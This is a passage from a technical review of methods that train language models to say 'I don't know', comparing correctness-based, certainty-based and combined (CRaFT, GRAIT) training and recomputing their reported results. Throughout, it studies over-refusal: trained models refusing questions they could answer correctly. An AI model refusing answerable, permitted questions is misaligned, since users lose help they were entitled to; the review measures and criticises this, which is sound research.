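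Leaving out the middle 70% of questions may have helped too. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of filtering with a probe that sorted questions into known and unknown. One version of Llama 3 8B was trained on randomly chosen questions and another on the quarter that the probe classified with the most confidence. The filtered version's F1_rel was 1.4 points higher on TriviaQA and 1.5 points higher on Natural Questions. The probe needed an answer key, but a developer can drop doubtful questions using any measure of certainty.

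Applying the certainty cut-off without training did almost as well as the trained 7B model on TriviaQA, where Chen and colleagues had chosen the cut-off using 100 labelled questions. It did much worse on Natural Questions, where it discarded two thirds of the model's right answers. Training seems to have taught the model more than how to apply the cut-off. At the same level of certainty, the trained model refused unknown questions more often than known ones, so it must have been using other information about whether its answer was right.

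Chen and colleagues also report both kinds of error for the 7B model on TriviaQA. It refused 22.3% of the known questions and gave wrong answers to 26.0% of the unknown ones. Since the initial model answered 45.2% of the questions correctly, these rates translate into shares of all the questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| After training | 36% | 15% | 49% |

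Training thus removed about 40 wrong answers per hundred questions, along with about 9 right ones. That looks far better than the result of Cheng and colleagues, whose training on correctness removed roughly 40 right answers and about 25 wrong ones from the same model, but much of the difference comes from grading. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the key exactly, which is why their initial model scored 45%, while Yang and colleagues measured 69% for it on nearly the same questions. Some of the "wrong" answers that training removed must have been right answers in different words, so the true number of right answers lost was higher than 9.

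The trained model was mostly confident in the wrong answers it still gave to unknown questions. The lowest token probability in these answers averaged 0.75, compared with 0.52 for the unknown questions it refused.

### Semantic-entropy tuning

Tjandra and colleagues wanted a method that also works when the model answers in full sentences, where string entropy fails. They took 2,000 questions for training and 500 for validation from each of four datasets. TriviaQA and Natural Questions contain general questions, and BioASQ contains biomedical ones. SQuAD's questions are about Wikipedia passages, which they withheld so that the model had to answer from memory.

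Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered each training question ten times, and a second model grouped the answers by meaning. If the semantic entropy was above the cut-off, the training target was "I don't know the answer". Otherwise, the target was an answer that Llama generated separately with low randomness, whether or not it was correct.

Unlike Chen and colleagues, they used an answer key to choose among their nine cut-offs, because they compared them by accuracy-engagement distance (AED), a score that depends on which answers are right. The training set needs no labels, but choosing a cut-off this way requires 500 labelled questions and nine training runs.

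The table compares the average AED of the untrained model with that of the trained ones, and lower is better. "Correctness" means training the model to refuse every training question it got wrong. Tjandra and colleagues call this method R-Tuning and call "string entropy" R-Tuning-U, but both of their versions use real refusals as targets instead of the "sure" and "unsure" phrases.

| Test | Untrained | Semantic entropy, grouped by Llama-3-70B | Semantic entropy, grouped by DeBERTa | String entropy | Correctness |
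|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, in-domain | 0.380 | 0.364 | 0.411 | 0.521 | 0.399 |
| Short answers, in-domain | 0.467 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.438 | 0.469 |
| Sentences, out-of-domain | 0.425 | 0.406 | 0.432 | 0.541 | 0.438 |
| Short answers, out-of-domain | 0.525 | 0.473 | 0.482 | 0.485 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy with the stronger grouping model improved on the untrained model in every row. Training on correctness made the model worse in three of the four rows, though by only 0.002 on in-domain short answers. The paper's headline reduction for sentences, up to 30.1%, is relative to string entropy, which did much worse than no training. Relative to the untrained model, AED fell by only 4% on in-domain sentences and 8% on in-domain short answers.

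String entropy does badly on sentences because paraphrases alone can raise it to 2.30 nats, above the highest cut-off. When this happens, the model learns to refuse questions it answered consistently, whichever cut-off in the range is used. A model that refuses everything has an AED of 0.707, and the string-entropy model trained and tested on BioASQ came close, at 0.654.

An AED can also be hard to interpret because it doesn't separately measure how much over-refusal the training caused. For a model that answers every question, it equals the error rate, so 0.380 means 62 right answers and 38 wrong ones in a hundred questions. A trained model could reach about 0.364 by avoiding 3 errors without losing a right answer, or by avoiding 10 errors and losing 5 right answers.

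Two features of the comparison favour semantic entropy over correctness. First, the researchers chose the best of nine cut-offs for semantic entropy using the same validation questions that supply the in-domain scores, while training on correctness had no cut-off to adjust. Second, a method can guess and still score well on AED, so one that refuses every question the model got wrong will score badly even if it refuses accurately. Semantic entropy is still ahead in the out-of-domain rows, which avoid the reuse of validation questions, but AED still favours it there.

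The method also depends on a separate model to group answers by meaning. On sentence-length answers, semantic entropy with DeBERTa, a small entailment model, did worse than no training. The good results came from using Llama-3-70B, which is nearly nine times the size of the model being trained. For short answers, where paraphrases are less of a problem, the choice of grouping model made little difference.

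Whether training helped depended on how often the untrained model was wrong. When answering in sentences, it got 58% of SQuAD questions wrong, and semantic-entropy training on any of the other three collections reduced its AED there from 0.583 to between 0.531 and 0.541. On TriviaQA it was wrong only 19% of the time, and training on the other collections raised its AED from 0.192 to between 0.210 and 0.223. When most answers are already right, a refusal is more likely to replace a correct one.

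Tjandra and colleagues think that semantic entropy separates the questions more clearly than correctness does, and so is easier to learn. That is plausible, because certainty depends only on the model, and a model's internal state looks much the same when it is confidently wrong as when it knows the answer. But the experiment was small. The training adjusted only a few of the model's parameters, and the researchers note that their trained models could not fit even the 2,000 training examples exactly. With more data or fuller training, the results for correctness might improve.

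### One log-probability per answer

Asaria and colleagues used their six small models to test the version of the idea that needs the fewest resources. Each initial model answered short factual questions. If the mean log-probability of an answer was above a cut-off, they trained the model to answer that question, and if it was below, they trained it to say "I'm not sure". For comparison, they trained the same models with refusals chosen by whether the answer was correct.

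At similar coverage, there was no statistically detectable difference between the two in the share of answers that were wrong. In a control, the model practised answering the hard questions instead of refusing them. This did not help, so the benefit did not come simply from extra practice on them.

The trained models had low coverage, answering only 8% to 38% of the test questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 55% of the questions correctly before training and about 32% afterwards, so it lost about two fifths of its correct answers. If the model trained on correctness had similar coverage and a similar error rate, it must have lost about as many. On this evidence, training on certainty instead of correctness removes the need for an answer key but does not reduce over-refusal.

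Asaria and colleagues also report seven useful refusals for each wasted one, but with such a heavy loss, that ratio can't describe the trained Llama-3.1-8B. The model had only about 45 wrong answers per hundred questions to begin with, so even if it refused every one of them and wasted 23 refusals, the ratio would be about two to one.

Their figure of 36% for confidently wrong items suggests a looser cut-off. Suppose the signal misses 36% of the 45 wrong answers (about 16) because the model is too confident in them. The model then refuses the other 29 and, at a ratio of seven wrong answers to one right, also refuses about 4 questions that it had right. It would still answer about 67% of the questions, far more than any model did in the comparison with correctness. Both figures are therefore consistent with coverage of about two thirds, and neither shows how well the signal works at coverage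 of 8% to 38%. Reducing coverage from 67% to the trained model's level would lose about 19 more right answers and avoid at most 16 more wrong ones.

The failure to detect a difference is also limited evidence that the methods are equally good. At 8% coverage, with about 56 answers from each model and a fifth of them wrong, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 15 percentage points between their error rates. At 38% coverage, with about 266 answers each, it could still produce a gap of about 7 points. The comparison could therefore miss a smaller but real advantage for either method. To show that the methods are equally good, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference matters, then collect enough answers to rule out anything larger.

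Chen and colleagues found such a difference with 2,000 test questions. On TriviaQA, training on correctness beat training on certainty by 4.4 points for the 7B model and 8.7 points for the 13B model. They used a different score and training method from the other study, so the two studies do not contradict each other, but together they make it unsafe to assume that an answer key adds nothing.

Matching the coverage also helped the certainty method somewhat, because the answer key in effect set the share of refusals in its training data. A developer without a key would have to choose that share without knowing how many of the model's answers were wrong. If a model is right 55% of the time, a natural choice is to mark the least certain 45% of its answers for refusal, but estimating the 55% requires at least a small labelled sample.

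## Combining correctness with certainty

Training on correctness teaches a model to refuse questions it would confidently get wrong, but also makes it refuse many it would get right. Using certainty alone can teach the model to repeat its own mistakes. In October 2024, Zhu and colleagues proposed CRaFT (Certainty Represented Knowledge Flow for Refusal-Aware Instruction Tuning), which uses both signals. They published it in 2025 at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference.

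CRaFT still needs an answer key to sort questions into known and unknown. It then uses certainty, together with a short trial run of fine-tuning, to leave out questions that might cause over-refusal. Zhu and colleagues blame over-refusal on two kinds of conflict in the training data. Static conflict means that some similar questions are paired with answers and others with refusals. Dynamic conflict means that the model learns to answer a question during training, so the question's refusal target becomes outdated.

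### Similar questions with opposite targets

In one example from the paper, the model correctly answers "Chicago" when asked which city has Chicago O'Hare International Airport. It gives the same answer for Chicago Rockford International Airport, where the correct answer is Rockford. A developer who chooses training targets by correctness will keep "Chicago" for O'Hare and use "I don't know" for Rockford. The two questions are nearly identical, as are the model's activations on them, and after training the model refuses the O'Hare question too.

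The argument for using certainty has three steps:

1. Selection by correctness often gives opposite targets to questions that the model represents almost alike.
2. The model can't easily tell such questions apart, so it learns to refuse some that it could have answered.
3. Certainty varies smoothly from one question to a similar one, so selecting by it as well separates the answers from the refusals.

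To check the first step, Zhu and colleagues recorded the last-layer activations for each question and plotted them with t-SNE, which places questions with similar activations close together. When they sorted MMLU questions by correctness alone, questions whose target was an answer overlapped heavily with those whose target was a refusal. The overlap shrank when they also selected by certainty.

They also defined a conflict rate. For each question i with a refusal target, a program finds the most similar question j among those with an answer target. Similarity is the cosine between their activations, rᵢ and rⱼ. The conflict rate is the share of refusal examples for which this highest similarity is above a cut-off τ:

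conflict rate = (number of refusal examples i with maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, rⱼ) > τ) / (number of refusal examples)

If three refusal examples have highest similarities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90, the conflict rate at a cut-off of 0.97 is two thirds, because two of the three are above it. Zhu and colleagues found many conflicts at that cut-off when they selected examples by correctness alone, and far fewer when they also used certainty.

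The fall in the conflict rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because similarity between last-layer activations partly reflects confidence. The model computes its next token directly from these activations, so two multiple-choice questions can have similar activations because the model gives option B a similar probability on both, even if one is about law and the other about chemistry. Pairing the most certain answers with the least certain refusals will therefore lower the conflict rate almost automatically.

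The rate also depends on the number of answer examples. Each refusal example is compared with its nearest answer example, which is likely to be further away when there are fewer of them, so a fair comparison needs the same number of answer examples in both sets. The rate also counts refusals that have an answer example nearby, but over-refusal depends more on the share of answerable questions that have a refusal nearby.

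### Whether the conflict causes over-refusal

Similar questions with opposite targets need not make a model refuse too much. Suppose a group of questions looks identical to the model, a share f of them has a refusal as the target, and the rest have the same answer, such as "Chicago". If the model refuses with probability q, its average training error on the group is:

error = −f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q)

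This is lowest when q = f. If the model then gives its most probable reply, it refuses every question in the group when f is above one half and none when f is below, so the conflict causes over-refusal or under-refusal depending on f. CRaFT's training sets contain four refusals for every answer, which makes over-refusal more likely overall, but the balance can differ within a group of similar questions.

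In *GRAIT*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA3-8B on MMLU questions, again with four refusal examples for every answer example. They compared three ways of choosing the answer examples from the questions the model knew: taking those with the highest correctness, choosing at random, and taking those with the lowest correctness, which most resemble the unknown questions. The table gives the results on new MMLU questions, as percentages. The initial model got 66.8% right.

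| Known questions used as answer examples | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest correctness | 50.4 | 6.9 | 42.7 |
| Random selection | 61.4 | 20.5 | 18.1 |
| Lowest correctness | 64.0 | 25.3 | 10.7 |

The version with the most static conflict refused the least and kept nearly all of the initial model's right answers, the opposite of what we would expect if static conflict mainly caused over-refusal. Refusals also fell on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, from 21.1% with the highest-correctness questions to 1.3% with the lowest. The researchers' explanation is that similar questions with different targets weaken the model's ability to learn refusal, which causes under-refusal.

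The result makes sense if the model learns how sure it must be before answering. If it is almost certain about every question it is trained to answer, nothing in the data teaches it to answer when it is moderately confident, and it may refuse whenever it has any doubt. Training it to answer borderline questions as well lowers the confidence it requires. The comparison covers only one model on multiple-choice questions, and GRAIT also selects and weights its refusal examples in its own way, but the differences in results are large. Removing static conflict can evidently increase over-refusal, even when it improves the overall balance between right and wrong answers.

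*GRAIT* also offers another explanation of why refusal spreads to known questions. Its method measures the influence of one training example on another question:

influence = η × ⟨∇L(training example), ∇L(other question)⟩

Here L is the error, ∇L is its gradient (how the error changes with each parameter), η is the size of the training step, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. A positive influence means a training step on the example also reduces the error on the other question.

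Zhu and colleagues measured how much each refusal example encouraged a model to refuse unknown questions and how much it encouraged the model to refuse known ones. The two measures were strongly correlated (0.886), so the examples that best teach a model to refuse what it doesn't know also tend to be the ones that most encourage it to refuse what it does know. An example can have this effect even without a close neighbour that has the opposite target. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can reduce over-refusal but can't eliminate it.

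They also found that the average gradient for refusal targets was nearly at right angles to the average gradient for answer targets. The inner product of the two was 0.008, compared with 0.103 for answer targets with themselves. So on average, training on answers does little to counteract the spread of refusals. But the effect must differ greatly between questions, since changing only the answer examples cut refusals from 43% to 11%.

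Work on other kinds of fine-tuning supports the idea that contradictory examples do damage, though it doesn't settle which error they cause. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuned models on examples they had been trained on, drawn from ten datasets. After training converged, the models still failed on about 15% of these examples, meaning they chose the right option in fewer than a fifth of repeated attempts. One of the five causes the researchers identified was inconsistency within the training data. A refusal target that contradicts similar examples could well be among those a model never learns.

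Safety training offers a closer parallel. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* attributes the refusal of harmless requests to pretraining, where a model learns similar representations for truly toxic prompts and ones that only look toxic. It proposes training the model to represent the two kinds differently before safety training. CRaFT leaves the representations as they are and removes some of the questions from the data.

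### Why certainty could help

For the third step of the argument, Zhu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. A model multiplies its last-layer activations r by a table of weights W and adds a constant b, which gives each possible next token a score, z = Wr + b. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

They argue that the probability of the right token can jump when r changes slightly, so two similar questions may differ greatly in correctness. But they say entropy changes smoothly, so the two questions will have similar certainty.

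The contrast is mistaken, because softmax has no jumps. The paper's own appendix derives the slope of the right token's probability, which exists for every value of r:

∂pₜ/∂r = pₜ × (Wₜ − Σⱼ pⱼWⱼ)

Entropy is computed from the same probabilities and is no steadier than the probability of the right option. If a question has two options whose scores differ by d, a small change in d changes the probability of the right option by at most 0.25 times that amount and the entropy by at most 0.22 times. But entropy ranges only from 0 to 0.69 nats here, while the probability ranges from 0 to 1, so entropy can change faster relative to its range.

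When a grader marks answers as right or wrong, a tiny shift in the model's probabilities can change the mark. If the model gives the right option 51% and the wrong one 49%, its most probable answer is right. Reversing the percentages makes that answer wrong, while the entropy stays at 0.69 nats. But for multiple-choice questions, CRaFT measures correctness as the probability of the right option, which would fall only from 0.51 to 0.49. That would still move the question across a threshold of 0.5, but a threshold on certainty would also separate some similar questions.

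Chance adds to the problem on open questions, because CRaFT samples ten answers and counts the right ones. Two questions that the model has an even chance of answering correctly each time have a 47% chance of falling on opposite sides of a threshold of five right answers.

A developer could avoid most of these accidental splits by leaving out questions whose correctness is close to the threshold, which does not require measuring certainty. Leaving them out would not help with the two airports, because the model may always be right about one and always wrong about the other.

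The airport example suggests a sounder reason for using certainty. Certainty depends only on the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world. If two multiple-choice questions produce the same last-layer activations, and the model gives option A a probability of 95% on both, its certainty is the same on both. But if A is right for one question and B for the other, correctness is 0.95 for the first and at most 0.05 for the second, even though the activations that determine the answer are identical.

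This version of the argument is exact only for one-token answers and the last layer. In longer answers, later tokens also draw on activations from earlier layers, which may differ between the questions. The probes that Tan and colleagues trained suggest that earlier layers may also contain signs of an error that the model's probabilities don't show.

### Refusals that become outdated

The second conflict arises because fine-tuning changes which questions a model can answer. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the question is how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United". The initial model wrongly answers 1, so the developer replaces the correct answer, 3, with "I don't know". During training, the model starts to favour 3, but the target is still "I don't know", so the example now trains the model to withhold the correct answer.

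To find such questions in advance, Zhu and colleagues use what they call rehearsal training. They fine-tune a copy of the initial model on about 1,000 questions that it already answers correctly and with certainty, using the true answers as targets. Then they measure the copy's correctness and certainty on the whole collection and compare them with the initial model's.

An open question is used for rehearsal only if all ten sampled answers are right and their average similarity is at least 0.995. A multiple-choice question is used only if the right option has a probability of at least 99%. These examples contain almost nothing new for the model, so any change on other questions should come from better use of facts it already holds. Such a change is plausible, since Kaplan and colleagues also saw accuracy on known facts rise early in fine-tuning as their model got used to the question format.

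LLaMA3-8B's correctness was below 0.5 on 5,175 MMLU questions. After rehearsal on 1,000 questions, it rose on 3,571 of them (69%). On TriviaQA, it rose on only 5,034 of 42,457 such questions (about 12%). Zhu and colleagues cite the 69% in their main text as confirmation of dynamic conflict but give the TriviaQA counts only in an appendix.

Both figures include any rise, however small. An MMLU question counts as improved if the probability of the right option rises from 0.10 to 0.11, although the model still can't answer it. If rehearsal had moved the probabilities up or down at random, about half the questions would have counted as improved. The excess over one half suggests a real tendency to rise, but the share of questions that went from unknown to known could be far below 69%.

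On TriviaQA, the smallest possible rise is one more right answer in ten, which is partly why the share is lower. Some of those rises will be luck. An unchanged model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly each time has about a 40% chance of scoring higher in a second set of ten answers. Measuring the initial model twice would show how many of the 5,034 rises to expect from luck.

The TriviaQA rehearsal was also much gentler than the final training it was meant to predict. For LLaMA3-8B, its maximum learning rate, which limits how much each step changes the parameters, was one eighth as high. Using 8,000 rehearsal questions instead of 1,000 raised the share that improved from 12% to 23%. The 12% may therefore understate how much the model's answers change in the final training. On MMLU, the number of rehearsal questions mattered less, and the share stayed between 63% and 69% with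 200 to 1,629 questions.

Rehearsal also differs from the real training because its targets are all answers, while four fifths of CRaFT's final training examples are refusals. The model may therefore improve on a question during rehearsal but not during the real training.

### How CRaFT chooses its examples

The full method combines certainty with rehearsal. For each question, μ is the initial model's correctness and σ is its certainty, and μ′ and σ′ are the same measures after rehearsal. The formulas below correct two places where the paper evidently swaps the terms, printing certainty for correctness in one and correctness for certainty in the other.

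1. **Measure the initial model.** For an open question, μ is the share of ten sampled answers that match the key, and σ is the average similarity of their embeddings. For a multiple-choice question, μ is the probability of the right option, and σ is the negative entropy over the options.
2. **Rehearse and measure again.** The changes are Δμ = μ′ − μ and Δσ = σ′ − σ.
3. **Sort by correctness.** Questions with μ at or above a threshold become candidates for answers. Questions below it become candidates for refusals, unless their correctness is rising (Δμ > 0), in which case they drop out.
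4. **Select by certainty.** The answer candidates with the highest σ keep their true answers as targets. The refusal candidates with the lowest σ get "I don't know".
5. **Train.** The developer fine-tunes the initial model, not the rehearsed copy, on one answer example for every four refusals.

The selection does not use the change in certainty, Δσ, although Zhu and colleagues list it among the four quantities the method uses. The training sets have 5,000 examples for MMLU and 10,000 for TriviaQA. During training, the prompt also includes an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model doesn't know the answer.

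The threshold for correctness seems to matter little. The counts after rehearsal use a threshold of 0.5, as does GRAIT. When Zhu and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 in *GRAIT*, the Truthful Helpfulness Score on MMLU stayed between 36.3 and 37.4.

The way answers are marked may matter more. In the first step, an open answer counts as right only if it exactly matches the key. By this standard, LLaMA3-8B scored below 0.5 on 48% of the TriviaQA training questions. On the test questions, where a reply only had to contain the right answer, it got 33% wrong. Random sampling also lowers accuracy, so marking can't explain the whole gap, but the model probably answered some of the questions in the refusal group correctly in different words.

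The paper gives two versions of the rule for dropping questions. In a figure caption, the rule excludes questions whose correctness rises, as in step 3 above. In the main text and the algorithm, it also excludes those whose correctness stays the same. The difference matters a lot for TriviaQA, because if a model gets a question wrong ten times out of ten, its correctness can't fall any lower. Under the stricter rule, CRaFT would never train a model to refuse a question that it always got wrong, which can hardly be the intention.

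MMLU also had too few eligible questions for the training set described. A set of 5,000 with four refusals per answer needs 4,000 refusals, but LLaMA3-8B had 5,175 questions below 0.5, and 3,571 of them improved, which leaves at most 1,604. The researchers must have repeated examples, used a smaller training set or departed from the rule in some other way. If they used all 1,604, certainty did not affect which unknown questions became refusals, because none were left out.

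### The four example questions under CRaFT

The four questions used to show how correctness and certainty can disagree also illustrate how CRaFT treats each kind of question. Suppose the training data has room for one answer and one refusal, the threshold is 0.5, and rehearsal changes nothing. Certainty is the average similarity of the ten answers to a question, assuming that different answers have a similarity of 0.5.

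| Question | Ten answers | Correctness | Certainty | Candidate for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Right ten times | 1.0 | 1.00 | Answer | Kept, with the true answer |
| Q2 | The same wrong answer ten times | 0 | 1.00 | Refusal | Dropped |
| Q3 | Right six times, four different wrong answers | 0.6 | 0.67 | Answer | Dropped |
| Q4 | Right twice, eight different wrong answers | 0.2 | 0.51 | Refusal | Kept, with "I don't know" |

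Q2 ranks last among the refusal candidates because the model's certainty in its answer is high, and Q3 ranks last among the answer candidates because the model's certainty is low. If rehearsal had raised Q4 from two right answers to three, CRaFT would have dropped it too, although the model would still have answered it wrong most of the time.

Real training sets hold more examples, but the selection for TriviaQA is still severe. LLaMA3-8B had about 45,000 answer candidates for 2,000 places, so only the most certain 4% were chosen. It had at most 37,423 refusal candidates for 8,000 places, so at least one in five was chosen. Questions that the model got right six times out of ten, or on which it repeated the same wrong answer, had almost no chance of being chosen.

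The training data therefore contain few examples of refusing questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly, at least for TriviaQA. More may have remained for MMLU, where refusal candidates were scarce. CRaFT treats Q2 better than a method based on certainty alone, which would train the model on its own wrong answer. But selection by correctness would have trained the model to refuse Q2, whereas CRaFT drops it to avoid the conflict with Q1. If a model is as sure that Rockford's airport is in Chicago as it is about O'Hare, CRaFT will keep the question about O'Hare and drop the one about Rockford. The trained model should then be more willing to answer the O'Hare question, and will probably keep getting the Rockford question wrong.

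This may be a sensible trade if a model can't tell its confident errors from its knowledge. But the success of probes suggests that a model could sometimes learn to tell them apart from suitable examples, and CRaFT removes most of those examples.

Dropping questions like Q3 also has a drawback. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on questions a model sometimes gets right made its answers to similar questions more reliable, and the GRAIT experiment preserved the most right answers when it used borderline known questions. CRaFT's data cover questions where the model is almost certain or very unsure, with four refusals for every answer. They don't cover questions it would get right six times out of ten, and a model trained on them may well refuse those.

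## What the combined method did to over-refusal

Zhu and colleagues ran eight tests of CRaFT, four on LLaMA2-7B-Chat and four on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. They trained one copy of each model on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and another on open questions from TriviaQA. The MMLU copies then answered 1,540 new MMLU questions and 1,172 science questions from ARC-Challenge. The TriviaQA copies answered 11,313 new TriviaQA questions and 3,610 from Natural Questions.

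The main comparison is with correctness-only data, which also contain four refusals for every answer. The table gives percentages of the test questions.

| Model and test | Initial model: right / wrong | Correctness only: right / wrong / refused | CRaFT: right / wrong / refused | THS, correctness only | THS, CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, MMLU | 45.6 / 52.8 | 44.5 / 39.6 / 15.9 | 43.9 / 36.4 / 19.7 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
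| LLaMA2, ARC-Challenge | 53.9 / 46.0 | 55.8 / 38.1 / 6.1 | 54.7 / 35.9 / 9.4 | 11.1 | 12.6 |
| LLaMA2, TriviaQA | 54.0 / 46.0 | 41.3 / 18.3 / 40.4 | 38.5 / 12.9 / 48.6 | 19.7 | 23.3 |
| LLaMA2, Natural Questions | 29.3 / 70.7 | 16.2 / 27.6 / 56.2 | 15.8 / 22.4 / 61.8 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| LLaMA3, MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 | 53.3 / 9.6 / 37.1 | 20.4 | 34.0 |
| LLaMA3, ARC-Challenge | 80.6 / 19.5 | 79.4 / 16.2 / 4.4 | 74.1 / 12.7 / 13.2 | 12.2 | 21.4 |
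| LLaMA3, TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 45.6 | 18.8 | 21.5 |
| LLaMA3, Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 | 17.2 / 25.6 / 57.2 | 19.0 / 27.5 / 53.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

CRaFT scored higher on THS in all eight tests. In seven of them it also refused more questions and gave fewer right answers. The exception is LLaMA3 on Natural Questions, where right answers rose by 1.8 points and wrong ones by 1.9.

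These results don't support Zhu and colleagues' description of CRaFT as a remedy for over-refusal. The results are only totals, so we can't count how many known questions each model refused. But right and wrong answers both fell, so it seems unlikely that the model refused fewer of the questions it knew.

### What improved

The largest gain in THS was for LLaMA3 on MMLU, where the model refused 22.6 percentage points more of the questions after CRaFT than after correctness-only training. Right answers fell by 10.6 points and wrong answers by 12.0, so nearly half of the extra refusals replaced a right answer. Of the questions the model still answered, it got 85% right, up from 75%.

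THS rose by 13.6 points because the penalty for a wrong answer on this test is about two points. With a one-point penalty, the gain would be only 1.4. On ARC-Challenge, where LLaMA3 initially answered 81% of questions correctly, the penalty is 4.1 points. THS rose by 9.2 there even though 60% of CRaFT's extra refusals replaced right answers. With a one-point penalty, it would have fallen by 1.8.

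Refusing more can also raise THS without any improvement in which questions a model refuses. Let R be the share of questions refused, s the share of those refusals that replace a right answer, and k the price of an error. If training changes nothing else, then:

THS = R × [k(1 − s) − s]

As long as the refusals are better than random, the score grows in proportion to their number. On TriviaQA, s was nearly the same for both kinds of training data, at 31% and 32% for LLaMA2 and 52% and 51% for LLaMA3, so most of CRaFT's gain there came from refusing more. Keeping s steady while refusing more is still somewhat hard, because the extra refusals should fall on questions where the model is less unsure.

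The two smallest multiple-choice gains, 1.2 and 1.5 points for LLaMA2, may be due to chance. With 1,540 questions, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

### Prompting and plain tuning

Two further comparisons help show where the over-refusal comes from. One gives the initial model the same prompt that all the trained models received, which allows it to say "I don't know". The other, plain tuning, trains the model on the true answers to randomly chosen questions. These are the results for LLaMA3.

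| Test | Prompt only: right / wrong / refused | THS | Plain tuning: right / wrong / refused | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50.0 / 17.0 / 33.0 | 15.6 | 69.5 / 30.5 / 0 | 8.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 65.3 / 14.4 / 20.3 | 5.6 | 80.3 / 19.7 / 0 | −1.3 |
| TriviaQA | 53.9 / 20.8 / 25.3 | 12.0 | 55.0 / 38.1 / 6.9 | −21.8 |
| Natural Questions | 31.1 / 38.6 / 30.3 | 5.0 | 21.0 / 48.5 / 30.5 | −11.7 |

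With the prompt alone, LLaMA3 refused 33.0% of the MMLU questions. Correctness-only training cut this to 14.5% and brought the share of right answers back to within three points of its original level. Refusals also fell below the prompted level on the other three multiple-choice tests. Correctness-only data therefore caused little over-refusal on multiple-choice questions, so CRaFT had little to reduce on the tests where its gains are largest.

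Over-refusal does occur on open questions. Training on correctness alone raised LLaMA3's refusal rate well above the prompted level, to 41% on TriviaQA and 57% on Natural Questions. Most of this increase remained with CRaFT. Its LLaMA3 model answered 54.4% of the TriviaQA questions, while the initial model had answered 66.8% correctly, so the CRaFT model must have refused questions that the initial model got right, amounting to at least 12.4% of the total.

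Some of the lost right answers became wrong answers rather than refusals. Plain tuning cut LLaMA3's right answers on TriviaQA from 66.8% to 55.0%, while the model refused only 6.9% of questions. On Natural Questions, the plainly tuned model refused as often as the prompted one but gave ten points fewer right answers and ten points more wrong ones. Tuning on TriviaQA seems to have made the model's answers less accurate. Zhu and colleagues explain that forcing a model to answer can weaken its ability to refuse, but that can't account for the Natural Questions result, where the refusal rate did not change.

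CRaFT also scored lower than a prompt asking the untrained model to admit ignorance in one test, Natural Questions with LLaMA3, by 0.4 to 5.0. With LLaMA2, CRaFT beat the prompt on all four datasets, by 1.7 to 11.8 points.

### Certainty and rehearsal separately

Zhu and colleagues also added CRaFT's two components, selection by certainty and the rehearsal filter, to correctness-only data one at a time.

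| Model and test | Certainty added: right / wrong / refused | THS | Rehearsal added: right / wrong / refused | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, MMLU | 39.7 / 31.0 / 29.3 | 13.0 | 38.4 / 32.1 / 29.5 | 11.5 |
| LLaMA2, ARC-Challenge | 51.4 / 32.3 / 16.3 | 13.5 | 52.5 / 32.9 / 14.6 | 13.9 |
| LLaMA2, TriviaQA | 45.2 / 20.5 / 34.3 | 21.1 | 38.5 / 15.7 / 45.8 | 20.1 |
| LLaMA2, Natural Questions | 21.2 / 38.8 / 40.0 | 5.2 | 14.6 / 22.1 / 63.3 | 5.4 |
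| LLaMA3, MMLU | 57.5 / 15.3 / 27.2 | 27.2 | 62.1 / 18.4 / 19.5 | 25.0 |
| LLaMA3, ARC-Challenge | 75.8 / 14.9 / 9.3 | 13.9 | 78.2 / 17.3 / 4.5 | 6.5 |
| LLaMA3, TriviaQA | 49.1 / 18.0 / 32.9 | 12.8 | 43.0 / 11.2 / 45.8 | 20.5 |
| LLaMA3, Natural Questions | 22.3 / 41.6 / 36.1 | −5.8 | 15.8 / 23.5 / 60.7 | −0.1 |

Adding certainty raised THS in six of the eight tests. It increased right answers by 3.7 to 5.1 points in all four open-question tests but reduced them by 3.6 to 6.4 points in all four multiple-choice tests.

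The open-question results are the best evidence in the paper that certainty can reduce over-refusal. For LLaMA2 on TriviaQA, refusals fell from 40.4% to 34.3%, and 64% of the recovered answers were correct. The recovered answers were less accurate elsewhere. For LLaMA3 on Natural Questions, only about a quarter were correct, so THS fell even though the model gave more correct answers.

The number of candidates may explain the difference between formats. Without the rehearsal filter, LLaMA3 had more than five refusal candidates for every place on TriviaQA, so selection by certainty could restrict the refusals to questions on which the model was very unsure, which should make it refuse less. On MMLU it had only 1.3 candidates per place, so certainty could hardly change which refusals were selected. Selection mainly replaced the answer examples with ones the model was almost sure of, and that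 seems to raise the confidence a model needs before it answers. Zhu and colleagues also trained the two formats differently, updating all the model's parameters for open questions but using a lighter method for multiple choice.

The rehearsal filter increased refusals in most tests, although it was meant to reduce them by removing refusal targets that may become outdated. When added to correctness-only data, it lowered correct answers and raised refusals in all eight tests, though refusals rose by only 0.1 points for LLaMA3 on ARC-Challenge. When added to data already selected by certainty, it raised refusals in six tests, including all four with open questions, where they rose by 13 to 22 points. On TriviaQA, this increase cancelled the reduction in over-refusal that selecting data by certainty had achieved.

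The stricter version of the filter may be one reason. It would drop every question the model always gets wrong and keep only those it sometimes gets right. Training on those would teach the model to refuse questions it partly knows.

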